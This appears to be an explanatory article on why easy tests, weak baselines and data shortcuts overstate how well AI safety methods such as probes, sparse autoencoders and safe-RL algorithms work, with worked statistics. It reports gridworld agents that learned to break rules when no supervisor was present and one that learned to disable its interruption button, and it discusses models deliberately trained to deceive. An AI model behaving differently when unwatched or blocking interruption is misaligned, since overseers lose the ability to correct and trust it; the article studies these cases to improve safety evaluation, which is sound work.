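# How Easy Tasks Inflate Confidence in AI Safety Methods Tested on Toy Environments

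## What is a toy environment, and why test safety methods in one?

A toy environment is a small artificial task, dataset or model built to stand in for a harder real problem. Much AI safety research depends on such stand-ins. Researchers often first test a safety method (any technique meant to make an AI system behave well, or to detect or explain when it does not) in a game on a small grid, on a few thousand AI-written conversations, or on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Readers of the published score then have to decide what they can infer from it about the systems people use, or about systems nobody has built yet.

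Suppose a research group builds a detector for flattery in a chatbot, using numbers that the chatbot computes internally while it handles a conversation. (This example is invented, but real ones are much like it.) The group tests the detector on 1,000 conversations, half of them flattering, and reports a score of 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A colleague then writes a much simpler program that ignores the chatbot's internals and counts words. "Absolutely" and "brilliant" raise a conversation's flattery rating, while "however" and "actually" lower it. This program scores 0.94. The detector still separates flattering conversations from the rest, but its score is now much weaker evidence that the group has found how the chatbot represents flattery, because the wording alone is enough to do nearly as well.

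### Scores, baselines and headroom

The score in the example is an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives every case a number, with higher numbers for more suspicious cases. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, which Sameni (2025) writes as $\Pr(x_p > x_n)$ in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. An AUROC of 0.95 means the detector ranks a random flattering conversation above a random plain one 95 times in 100. A detector scores 0.5 when its numbers for the two groups overlap completely, and 1.0 when a clean gap separates them (Howard, 2026, *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*).

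AUROC measures only ranking. A detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and good ranking on one dataset does not guarantee a usable threshold on another. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives an extreme case. A detector of harmful requests had a near-perfect AUROC on its original kind of data, but with the same threshold it then blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on topics that also come up in harmful ones.

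A score needs something to stand next to. The lowest reference point is a trivial predictor, a rule that learns nothing from the inputs, such as always giving the most common answer. That sounds too silly to matter, but if 95 of every 100 conversations are harmless, a program that answers "harmless" every time has an accuracy of 95 percent and catches nothing. (The AUROC is immune to this particular trick. A constant answer ties every pair, a tie counts as half, and the result is 0.5.)

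Researchers get a stronger comparison by testing a new method against a simple baseline, which is the plainest reasonable method for the task. For text, this is often a word counter like the colleague's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one. It turns each prompt into a list with one number per word in the vocabulary. Each number records how often the word occurs in that prompt, scaled down for words that appear in most prompts and up for rare ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns one weight per word so that the weighted sum predicts the label. An even simpler baseline in the paper uses only the number of characters in the prompt.

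The ceiling is the best score attainable on the task. Researchers seldom know it exactly, so they often estimate it by letting a method see the true labels, which no method could do in real use. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does this for lie detection. Choosing the best single detector for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best detector for each kind, after looking at the results, raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an estimate of how much improvement over the baseline was possible.

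That room is called headroom. It is the gap between the simple baseline's score and the ceiling, and it limits how much a better method can improve on the baseline. If the ceiling in the flattery example is 0.97, the headroom is 0.03, and the detector has closed a third of it. Headroom varies a good deal between tasks that look similar. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98 on spotting toxic text and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, since slurs and stock attack phrases give those away. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, word counts reached 0.83, while a method that used the model's internals reached 0.97. Counting "not" and "bad" separately, for example, doesn't show that "not bad" is praise.

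### Methods that look inside the model

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, it might ask the model a thousand questions and compare the answers. A white-box method also uses the model's internals, mostly its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output. A language model computes a long list of activations at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).

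The simplest white-box detector is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the usual form. If $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ and $w$ is a list of learned weights, the probe's score for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j .$$

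The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and averages over the text. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Google has put more elaborate probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, so how well such detectors work matters in practice.

The formula also shows why word counting is a natural baseline for a linear probe. Both take a weighted sum of a list of numbers, which are activations for the probe and word counts for the baseline. If both are trained on the same examples, the difference between their scores is a fair first measure of what the activations contribute.

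A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more ambitious. It is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has a readable meaning, such as "this text is in French" or "the user is wrong". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, set out the common training objective. The network turns an activation list $h$ into feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original as $b + Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training then minimises the average of

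$$\lVert h - (b + Dz)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z).$$

The left-hand term is the rebuilding error. The right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Neither term measures meaning, so an SAE can reach a low value while its features correspond to nothing a person would recognise. Researchers who hope for readable features therefore have to test for them separately, and they often do so in toy environments.

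### Three kinds of toy environment

Small game worlds are the oldest kind of toy environment in this field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests giving a program a simple goal, like moving a block, in a room full of vases, and seeing whether it learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to. The program usually learns by reinforcement, which means it tries actions and collects points. The best-known collection of these worlds is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), whose worlds resemble chessboards.

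Researchers use labelled datasets with planted properties mainly to test detectors. They write examples, or have a language model write them, so that some have the property of interest and the rest do not. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built one around a model's tendency to cave in to a user. An AI wrote the start of each conversation, in which a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. The researchers added a stock phrase of pushback, let the model under study reply, and had another AI label the reply as caving in or holding firm. Such labels are open to dispute. A human checked 100 examples from across their datasets and agreed with the AI on 88. The researchers balanced the length of the conversations between the two classes and controlled for several other giveaways, but they say that subtle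 differences probably remain.

The newest kind of toy environment is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding or fixing it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for humans. In *AuditBench*, for instance, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that all such work assumes these models resemble deployed models closely enough for findings about one to hold for the other.

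### Why researchers use them

The main reason to test a safety method in a toy environment is that the tester knows the right answer. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a commercial chatbot, so if an inspection tool finds nothing wrong with one, the tester cannot tell from that result alone whether the chatbot is sound or the tool is bad. If the tester planted a flaw and the tool misses it, the tool has clearly failed. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023) makes this case for deception, since a model that deceives well will by definition get past the people looking for it. The paper proposes starting with models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. In a simple enough game world, a researcher can also compute the best possible behaviour and so knows exactly how well any program could do. *ToyBox* (2018), which re-implements existing Atari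 games for testing learning programs, notes that complex environments designed for people rarely permit this.

Cost also pushes even well-funded groups towards simpler data. Kramár and colleagues found that training their Gemini probes on long texts cost over ten times as much as training on short ones, for similar results. They therefore trained on short texts and looked for probe designs that would also work on long ones, which ordinary designs handled poorly. Testing a method on a large model can take a lot of computing time, and a method under development needs hundreds of tests. A world of at most a hundred squares makes that many tests practical on a single machine.

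Toy environments also make experiments easier to repeat. Anyone can download a gridworld, and a researcher can control how each round starts and change one thing while holding the rest fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine each of their models 16 times with each set of tools, to average out luck. Experiments are harder to repeat on a commercial model that its maker updates every few weeks.

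The last reason, and the hardest to get around, is that some of the failures that most worry safety researchers would arise in systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can run experiments on those. Leike and colleagues chose their grid problems with very powerful future systems in mind. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had almost no strong evidence about AI systems that trick their own training process, and proposed producing the failure artificially, at first with heavy prompting and then with less and less. A demonstration that relies on heavy prompting shows only that the behaviour is possible. Demonstrations give more evidence of how likely the behaviour is as the training comes closer to what a developer would normally do.

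These are reasonable motives. A method that fails in a tiny grid probably will not be safe in a hospital or a bank, and it is much better to discover this in the grid. Leike and colleagues called their worlds "minimal safety checks" for this reason. However, passing such a check does not show that a method will be safe in a real setting.

### Three claims behind one score

When a paper reports that a method scored 0.95 in a toy environment, its authors or its readers may draw any of these conclusions:

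- The method works here, on this task and this kind of data.
- The method adds something that a simpler method lacks.
- The method will work on larger or more capable systems.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For "it works here", a good score on fresh examples of the same kind is enough. For "it adds something", the method has to beat a simple baseline run on the same examples with the same training labels. For "it will work on larger systems", the tester needs evidence of transfer, meaning that a result from one setting holds in another, such as a larger model or different data. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence about SAE features similarly. For a feature that is supposed to predict something, they count a correlation in the training data as weak evidence, a good score on unseen data alongside a relevant baseline as moderate, and success on new kinds of data, with checks for giveaways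 in the dataset, as stronger.

The claim that a method works here can be true even when the other two claims have no support. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) documented such a case with probes that sort harmful requests from harmless ones. On requests like those in their training data, the probes were right more than 98 percent of the time. A word-frequency classifier was right more than 95 percent of the time on most of the same datasets. But on two collections of harmful requests that were not in the training data, every probe recognised less than 44 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

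The same checks can also support the elaborate method. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation data, which supports the claim that the probe adds something.

Either of the two unsupported claims could also be true without the other. A probe may beat word counting by a wide margin on a small model but fail on a large one, or it may work equally well at every size but never beat word counting. An unsupported claim may still be true. The invented flattery detector might be far better than word counting on conversations where the chatbot flatters by leaving out a criticism, without using flattering words. The group cannot settle this with its 1,000 conversations, because nearly all the flattery in them was visible in the wording.

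## Why can passing an easy test leave the main question open?

The hypothetical flattery detector scored 0.95, and a program that only counts words scored 0.94. To judge whether the detector will work on larger chatbots, we need to know how often a detector that fails on them would still pass this test. If most such detectors would pass, the high score is weak evidence that this one will work.

### How far a pass moves belief

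Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic. Let $W$ be the claim that a method works at scale, and $\neg W$ the claim that it doesn't. After the method passes a test, the odds on $W$ are

$$\frac{P(W\mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg W\mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid W)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \neg W)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, the only factor that depends on the test result.

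Suppose a reader gives a new method a 0.30 chance of working at scale, or odds of 0.43. The method then passes an easy test, which methods that work at scale pass with probability 0.98 and methods that fail at scale pass with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, so the odds rise to 0.47 and the probability to about 0.32. If the method had instead passed a hard test with pass probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, the ratio would be 7, and the odds would rise to 3 and the probability to 0.75.

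| Test | P(pass) if it works at scale | P(pass) if it doesn't | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Passing the hard test gives far more support, even though a good method fails it 30 percent of the time. The easy test is still useful because failing it cuts belief in the method to 0.08, lower than failing the hard test does. This fits the idea of gridworlds as minimal safety checks. But with these numbers, only about 8 methods in 100 fail the easy test, so the tester usually learns very little.

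It would take 23 passes on easy tests to match one pass on the hard test, even if the easy tests were independent, which they rarely are. If the flattery detector passes one dataset because it responds to the word "brilliant", it will probably pass the next dataset from the same AI writer for the same reason.

The starting probability also matters. A reader who starts at 0.05 reaches only 0.27 after a pass on the hard test. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) generalizes this to scientific claims, arguing that accepting a result is warranted only when the test provides strong enough evidence given the prior probability.

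Nobody knows these probabilities for a real safety method. The chance that a bad method passes is especially hard to estimate, since it concerns methods that look fine now and fail later. Testing a simple baseline helps to estimate it roughly. The word counter would presumably miss flattery that avoids flattering words. If it still passes the test, at least one method with that weakness can pass, and the tester should set $P(\text{pass}\mid\neg W)$ high.

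### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) sets a similar standard for all evidence. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. The easy test above fails the second condition because a method that doesn't work at scale gets a worse result only 10 times in 100, compared with 90 times in 100 on the hard test.

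Mayo does not accept the likelihood ratio as a measure of severity, however, and both of the reasons apply to AI testing.

A likelihood ratio compares a claim only with the rival the tester picks. One white swan rules out "all swans are black", but it is weak evidence for "90 percent of swans are white" over "30 percent of swans are white". Suppose that four in five of the methods that fail at scale have a 0.05 chance of passing the hard test, while the rest exploit the wording and have a 0.30 chance. The weighted average is the 0.10 used above. A tester who forgets about the wording divides 0.70, the chance that a method that works at scale passes, by 0.05 instead of 0.10. That gives a ratio of 14 and a confidence of 0.86 that the method works at scale, instead of 0.75.

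Mayo's other reason is selection. Say a team tries ten variants of its method on the hard test and reports the best one. If none of them works at scale, and each has an independent 0.10 chance of passing, at least one passes with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. If they all work, at least one pass is almost certain. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.5, so belief should rise from 0.30 to only 0.40. Mayo objects that a ratio computed from the reported result alone stays at 7, however many variants the team tried.

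Critics reply that severity has the same problem. *Error and Inference* (2011), a sceptical review of this school of thought, asks why a likelihood-based measure would not work equally well, since severity also depends on how probable different results are when the claim is false. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo gives no general way to construct those probabilities. This is a fair point for AI tests, because "fails at scale" covers every way a method can fail, and on either account somebody has to judge how common each way is.

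The case against easy tests holds however this argument is resolved, because it requires only the weak form of severity. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) describes this as the principle that agreement with a claim is poor evidence for it if the testing method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim. According to the paper, most readers will probably find this principle uncontroversial.

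### Items that almost everyone passes

The discussion so far has treated a test as one event with two outcomes, pass or fail. Most tests have hundreds of items, and a method gets a score. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how much information each item adds.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the common two-parameter logistic model. They treat language models as the test-takers and prompts as the items, though the formula works equally well with safety methods as the test-takers. The probability of passing an item is

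$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which the chance of passing is one half, and the discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. How much an answer reveals about ability is the item's Fisher information,

$$I = a^2P(1-P).$$

The total information from a test is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of that total.

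An item that a test-taker passes half the time has information $0.25a^2$. An item that the test-taker passes 98 percent of the time has information $P(1-P)a^2 = 0.98\times0.02\times a^2 = 0.0196a^2$, about a thirteenth as much. A tester would need nearly 1,300 of the easier items to measure ability as precisely as 100 of the harder ones.

A high score barely changes when ability does. With $a=1$ and 100 identical items, a method that passes 98 on average would pass 99.3 if its ability rose by one unit. Chance alone shifts such a score by about 1.4 items, so the improvement is hard to distinguish from noise. A method that passes 50 on average would rise to 73, a gain much larger than the chance variation of about 5 items. The formula is symmetrical, so items that almost every method fails are just as uninformative.

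Using more discriminating items doesn't make an easy test informative. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that high discrimination makes little difference when an item's difficulty is far from the test-taker's ability. When the gap is large enough, higher discrimination can even reduce the information an item provides. If the discrimination $a$ doubles from 1 to 2 for the item with the 98 percent pass rate, while its difficulty stays the same, the information drops from 0.020 to 0.002 because the method is now almost certain to pass.

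Real safety benchmarks contain a lot of such items. On three of the benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the great majority of items carry very little information about a typical model, and a small minority carry most of it. A fourth benchmark, SimpleSafety, spreads it more evenly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that about ten items, each chosen to suit the model's estimated ability so far, ranked models on three of the benchmarks almost as the full versions did. The full versions had between 296 and 1,318 items. (Some researchers now pick items of middling difficulty on purpose, as Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, does.)

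### Shortcuts in the data

Even a test that is hard enough can mislead if some feature of its items reveals the answer but is unrelated to the property of interest. The best-documented case comes from natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. The task is meant to be impossible to answer from the hypothesis alone.

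Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and hid the premises. It got 67 percent right, while always giving the most common answer got 34 percent. The classifier could use clues left by the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They saw an image caption, wrote one sentence for each of the three answers, and fell into habits. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which rules out most activities. To write a sentence that might or might not be true, they often added a purpose, which made it longer. For a true sentence, they often replaced a word like "dog" with "animal", as the example in their instructions had done.

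The paper then split the test set into items the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. One of the best programs of the time scored 86.5 percent overall, but 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. So researchers had overestimated these programs. Still, 72.7 percent on a three-way choice is well above guessing, so the programs had probably also learned something about inference.

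Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets. A program that ignored the premise did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of them, and no better on the other four. On one dataset it scored 86.6 percent, when the best published result from any program was 80.6. For years the field had compared its programs with this kind of guessing, which made the task look much harder than it was.

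Safety benchmarks have had the same problem. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, often in multiple-choice form. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 percent without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the new answer pairs without the questions. It picked the correct answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

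Surface features of the benchmark's answers help reveal which ones are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six such features, including word count and the amount of hedging, to tell true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones, presumably because the natural reply to a question built on a misconception is "No".

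A high score on partial input shows that a method without the intended ability could have passed the test, and the probability of such a pass is the one that matters in the likelihood ratio. The score doesn't prove that a model with the full input relies on the shortcut, since the model may ignore it when it can see the question. Using the shortcut can also take real skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models given only the answer options sometimes infer the missing question and then solve it.

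### What a probe can learn by itself

When a linear or more complex probe predicts a property well, the model may have computed that property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from input information that the activations still carry.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a neat way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 labels in all. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might get the label for past-tense verbs in every sentence. No language model has any reason to represent these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

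$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A small neural network, used as a probe on activations from the early language model ELMo, tagged 97.3 percent of words correctly. It also got 92.8 percent on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe got 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the random labels, so it too memorised a good deal, but its selectivity was higher, at 26.0. A reader who saw only the nearly identical scores on the real task would not know that the neural network could have memorised nearly everything.

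Selectivity can also change what a researcher concludes about the model. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy alone would suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small lead may come from word identity being easier to read there.

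Researchers still use the method. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used probes to look for correct answers in the activations of six language models, and counted a success if the answer was among a probe's ten best guesses. On a task about the colours of objects, probes succeeded more than 82 percent of the time in six cases, but the control task showed that all six were false positives. The probes had learned which colours are common, and ten guesses cover most of those.

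*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. For a dataset like the one in the flattery example, that is too generous. A probe that only picks up "brilliant" would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would earn a high selectivity while knowing no more about flattery than the word counter does. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, requires two controls for this reason. One is a task with random labels, and the other is the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. (When the surface classifier already does very well, the activations have little left to add.)

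### Imprecision and invalidity

Tests with little headroom and tests with shortcuts both produce scores that are hard to interpret, but they need different repairs. A test with too little headroom is imprecise, meaning that it measures the right thing too roughly to tell good methods from mediocre ones. A test with a shortcut is invalid, because it measures something else. A simple way to write a score on $n$ items is

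$$\text{score} = q + \beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is what the tester wants to know, $\beta$ is whatever the shortcut contributes, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The typical size of $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while $\beta$ stays the same however large $n$ becomes.

Suppose two flattery detectors are right on 95 and 94 percent of conversations. With 1,000 conversations, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and the order could easily be luck. With 100,000 conversations the error is about 0.07 points and the gap is clear. But if the flattery in all 100,000 shows in the wording, the tester has a very exact measurement of how well the detectors do on flattery that shows in the wording. (More items also stop helping once the baseline reaches the ceiling. After that only harder items will do.)

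The language-inference datasets are an example of this. In Poliak and colleagues' comparison, the hypothesis-only program had its largest relative gains over always giving the most common answer on the two largest datasets, which had roughly 550,000 and 425,000 examples. Making a test harder doesn't guarantee that it is valid either. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark. It has ten answer options instead of four, and an AI wrote many of the new wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which never saw the questions, got 39 percent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25 percent, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10 percent.

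Item information can't show whether a test is valid, because it describes how well an item measures whatever ability the items share. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that did well on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests. The refusal benchmarks therefore partly measure a general readiness to refuse, and a model can raise its score on them by refusing more of everything. The researchers note that reproducing a benchmark's scores with a short test is no evidence that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

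To catch an invalid method, a tester needs a test that a method measuring the wrong thing would probably fail. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), following Mayo, treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict as a hypothesis, and builds a test to catch algorithms for which the claim is false.

To repair TruthfulQA, *Judging by the Cover* removed the pairs that did most to give the answers away, leaving 476 of 790. On the smaller set, the AUROC of the six surface features fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and 14 language models kept nearly the same ranking. The low AUROC rules out only those six features as giveaways. An earlier clean-up of another benchmark, HellaSwag, produced a subset called GoldenSwag, on which models did worse when prompted with the answer options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options,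 it reached 93 percent on the cleaned subset and 87 percent on the original.

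## What happened when safety methods were first tested in small games and on simple images?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, easy enough that an ordinary neural network reads more than 99 percent of them correctly. An attacker can alter a digit so that it looks much the same to a person but the network misreads it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten proposed detectors for altered images. Two of them caught about 98 percent of the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of objects, the same two designs could catch 70 percent of altered pictures only by also flagging 40 percent of the unaltered ones. At those rates, if one picture in a hundred were altered, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged pictures would be altered ones.

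The two detectors' inventors had not said their methods would work on CIFAR-10, but a reader who saw only the scores on digits could not tell how badly they would do there. Even on digits, an attacker who knew about the detector could get past it. Carlini and Wagner warned against evaluating on MNIST alone.

### A game with a hidden score

In November 2017, Leike and colleagues released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of game worlds that each have two scoring rules. The agent, the program that plays, learns from a visible reward. A second rule, the performance function, scores how well the agent does what the designers want, and the agent never sees it. In some of the worlds the two rules differ, which imitates a designer who forgot to include something in the reward.

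In the absent supervisor world, the agent loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The short route takes 3 moves and crosses a yellow tile, while the long route takes 9 moves and avoids it. Each round has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the agent can see whether one is present. Stepping on the tile lowers the visible reward by 30 points only when the supervisor is present, but the performance function subtracts the 30 points even when the supervisor is absent.

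| Route | Supervisor | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Present | 17 | 17 |
| Short | Absent | 47 | 17 |
| Long | Either | 41 | 41 |

An agent maximises visible reward by taking the long route when supervised and the short route otherwise. It then averages 44 visible points but only 29 hidden ones, while an agent that always takes the long route gets 41 of each.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million moves in each world. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent, and both collected high visible rewards and poor hidden scores in several other worlds. The researchers expected this, since neither program had any way to handle unstated wishes. In a world with an off-switch, A2C learned to press a button that stops the game from interrupting it, while Rainbow ignored the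 button, as theory had predicted.

### Is a simple grid only a test of ordinary learning?

In the absent supervisor world, the agent only has to reach the goal without crossing the yellow tile. Some safety researchers object that when the right policy is this simple, the world tests only ordinary reinforcement learning. If a designer adds the missing penalty to the visible reward, a standard program will learn the long route. In real life, the hard part is finding out what people would mind, and the grid has no people to learn about. Anyone can also work out the result on paper, so the experiment seldom surprises anybody. More impressive graphics don't help if the safe policy is still simple.

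The usual defence of gridworlds, that they serve as minimal safety checks, is mostly right, but it holds only if the grid provides what a method needs. A method that relies on detailed human feedback has little to work with in a grid, so it might fail there but succeed elsewhere.

Leike and colleagues anticipated some of this. They wrote that training an agent by peeking at the performance function would not be progress, and that an agent that passed every test in a suite could still have problems. As a next step, they proposed more complex environments, such as 3D worlds with physics.

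### A plain penalty against an elaborate one

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D worlds in which a robot has to reach a spot, press a button or push a box. The worlds contain fragile vases, forbidden areas and moving obstacles, and the layout changes every round. Eighteen of the worlds measure safety. Here the agent does see what counts as unsafe, because each step brings both a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, which is 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The task is to find policy settings $\theta$ that solve

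$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

In the experiments $d$ was 25, so a robot could average at most 25 unsafe steps in a round of 1,000.

A standard way to handle such a limit is to put a price on unsafe steps. Write $J_r$ for the expected total reward and $J_c$ for the expected total cost. The Lagrangian method solves

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big),$$

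where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price. If the robot exceeds 25 unsafe steps per round, $\lambda$ rises and unsafe steps become more expensive. If it stays below 25, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. This spares the designer from having to guess the right price in advance.

Achiam and others introduced a more elaborate method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), in 2017. At every update, CPO computes the penalty from scratch by solving an approximate version of the constrained problem for small changes to the policy. Ray and colleagues compared it with the Lagrangian method, which they added to two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The figures below are averages over the 18 worlds, scaled so that PPO without a safety measure scores 1.

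| Method | Reward | Excess over the cost limit | Rate of unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety measure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no safety measure | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The plain method stayed close to the limit, while CPO exceeded it by 59 percent of the amount that a program ignoring safety did. CPO earned more than twice the plain method's reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that respects it. The result contradicted the 2017 paper. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO that mattered more here, and inferred that CPO's earlier test worlds had been easier. They ran each method only three times per world, tuned the settings by hand, and left out one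 component of the original CPO experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The plain method also had a weakness that you can't see from the violation scores alone. With a four-legged robot, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier overshot the limit by only 0.02 on the same scale, but the robot got nothing done and the reward was 0.00.

### One random goal in a larger world

Safety Gym tells the agent which steps are unsafe. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant for cases where the designer can't list everything that the agent should leave alone. It rests on the idea that breaking things usually makes many different goals harder to reach. The designer therefore gives the agent some arbitrary extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

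$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $n$ is the number of extra goals. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the score the agent could later get on goal $i$ after taking that action, $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the score it could get after doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

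AUP first worked in gridworlds with a few dozen possible situations. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test where coloured cells live and die according to their neighbours, and the agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The agent loses no points for destroying green patterns, but the test measures how much it disturbs them. *SafeLife 1.0* said that AUP and a similar method needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

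In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife. One of the small gridworlds had needed about five random goals, but in SafeLife they used only one. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it had seen into one number, and used that number as the reward for the extra goal. They did not choose this reward to protect green cells. The table compares AUP with PPO without a penalty. Its last column describes a simple baseline that penalises every cell that differs from its starting state.

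| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Above PPO | Also few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar to PPO | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
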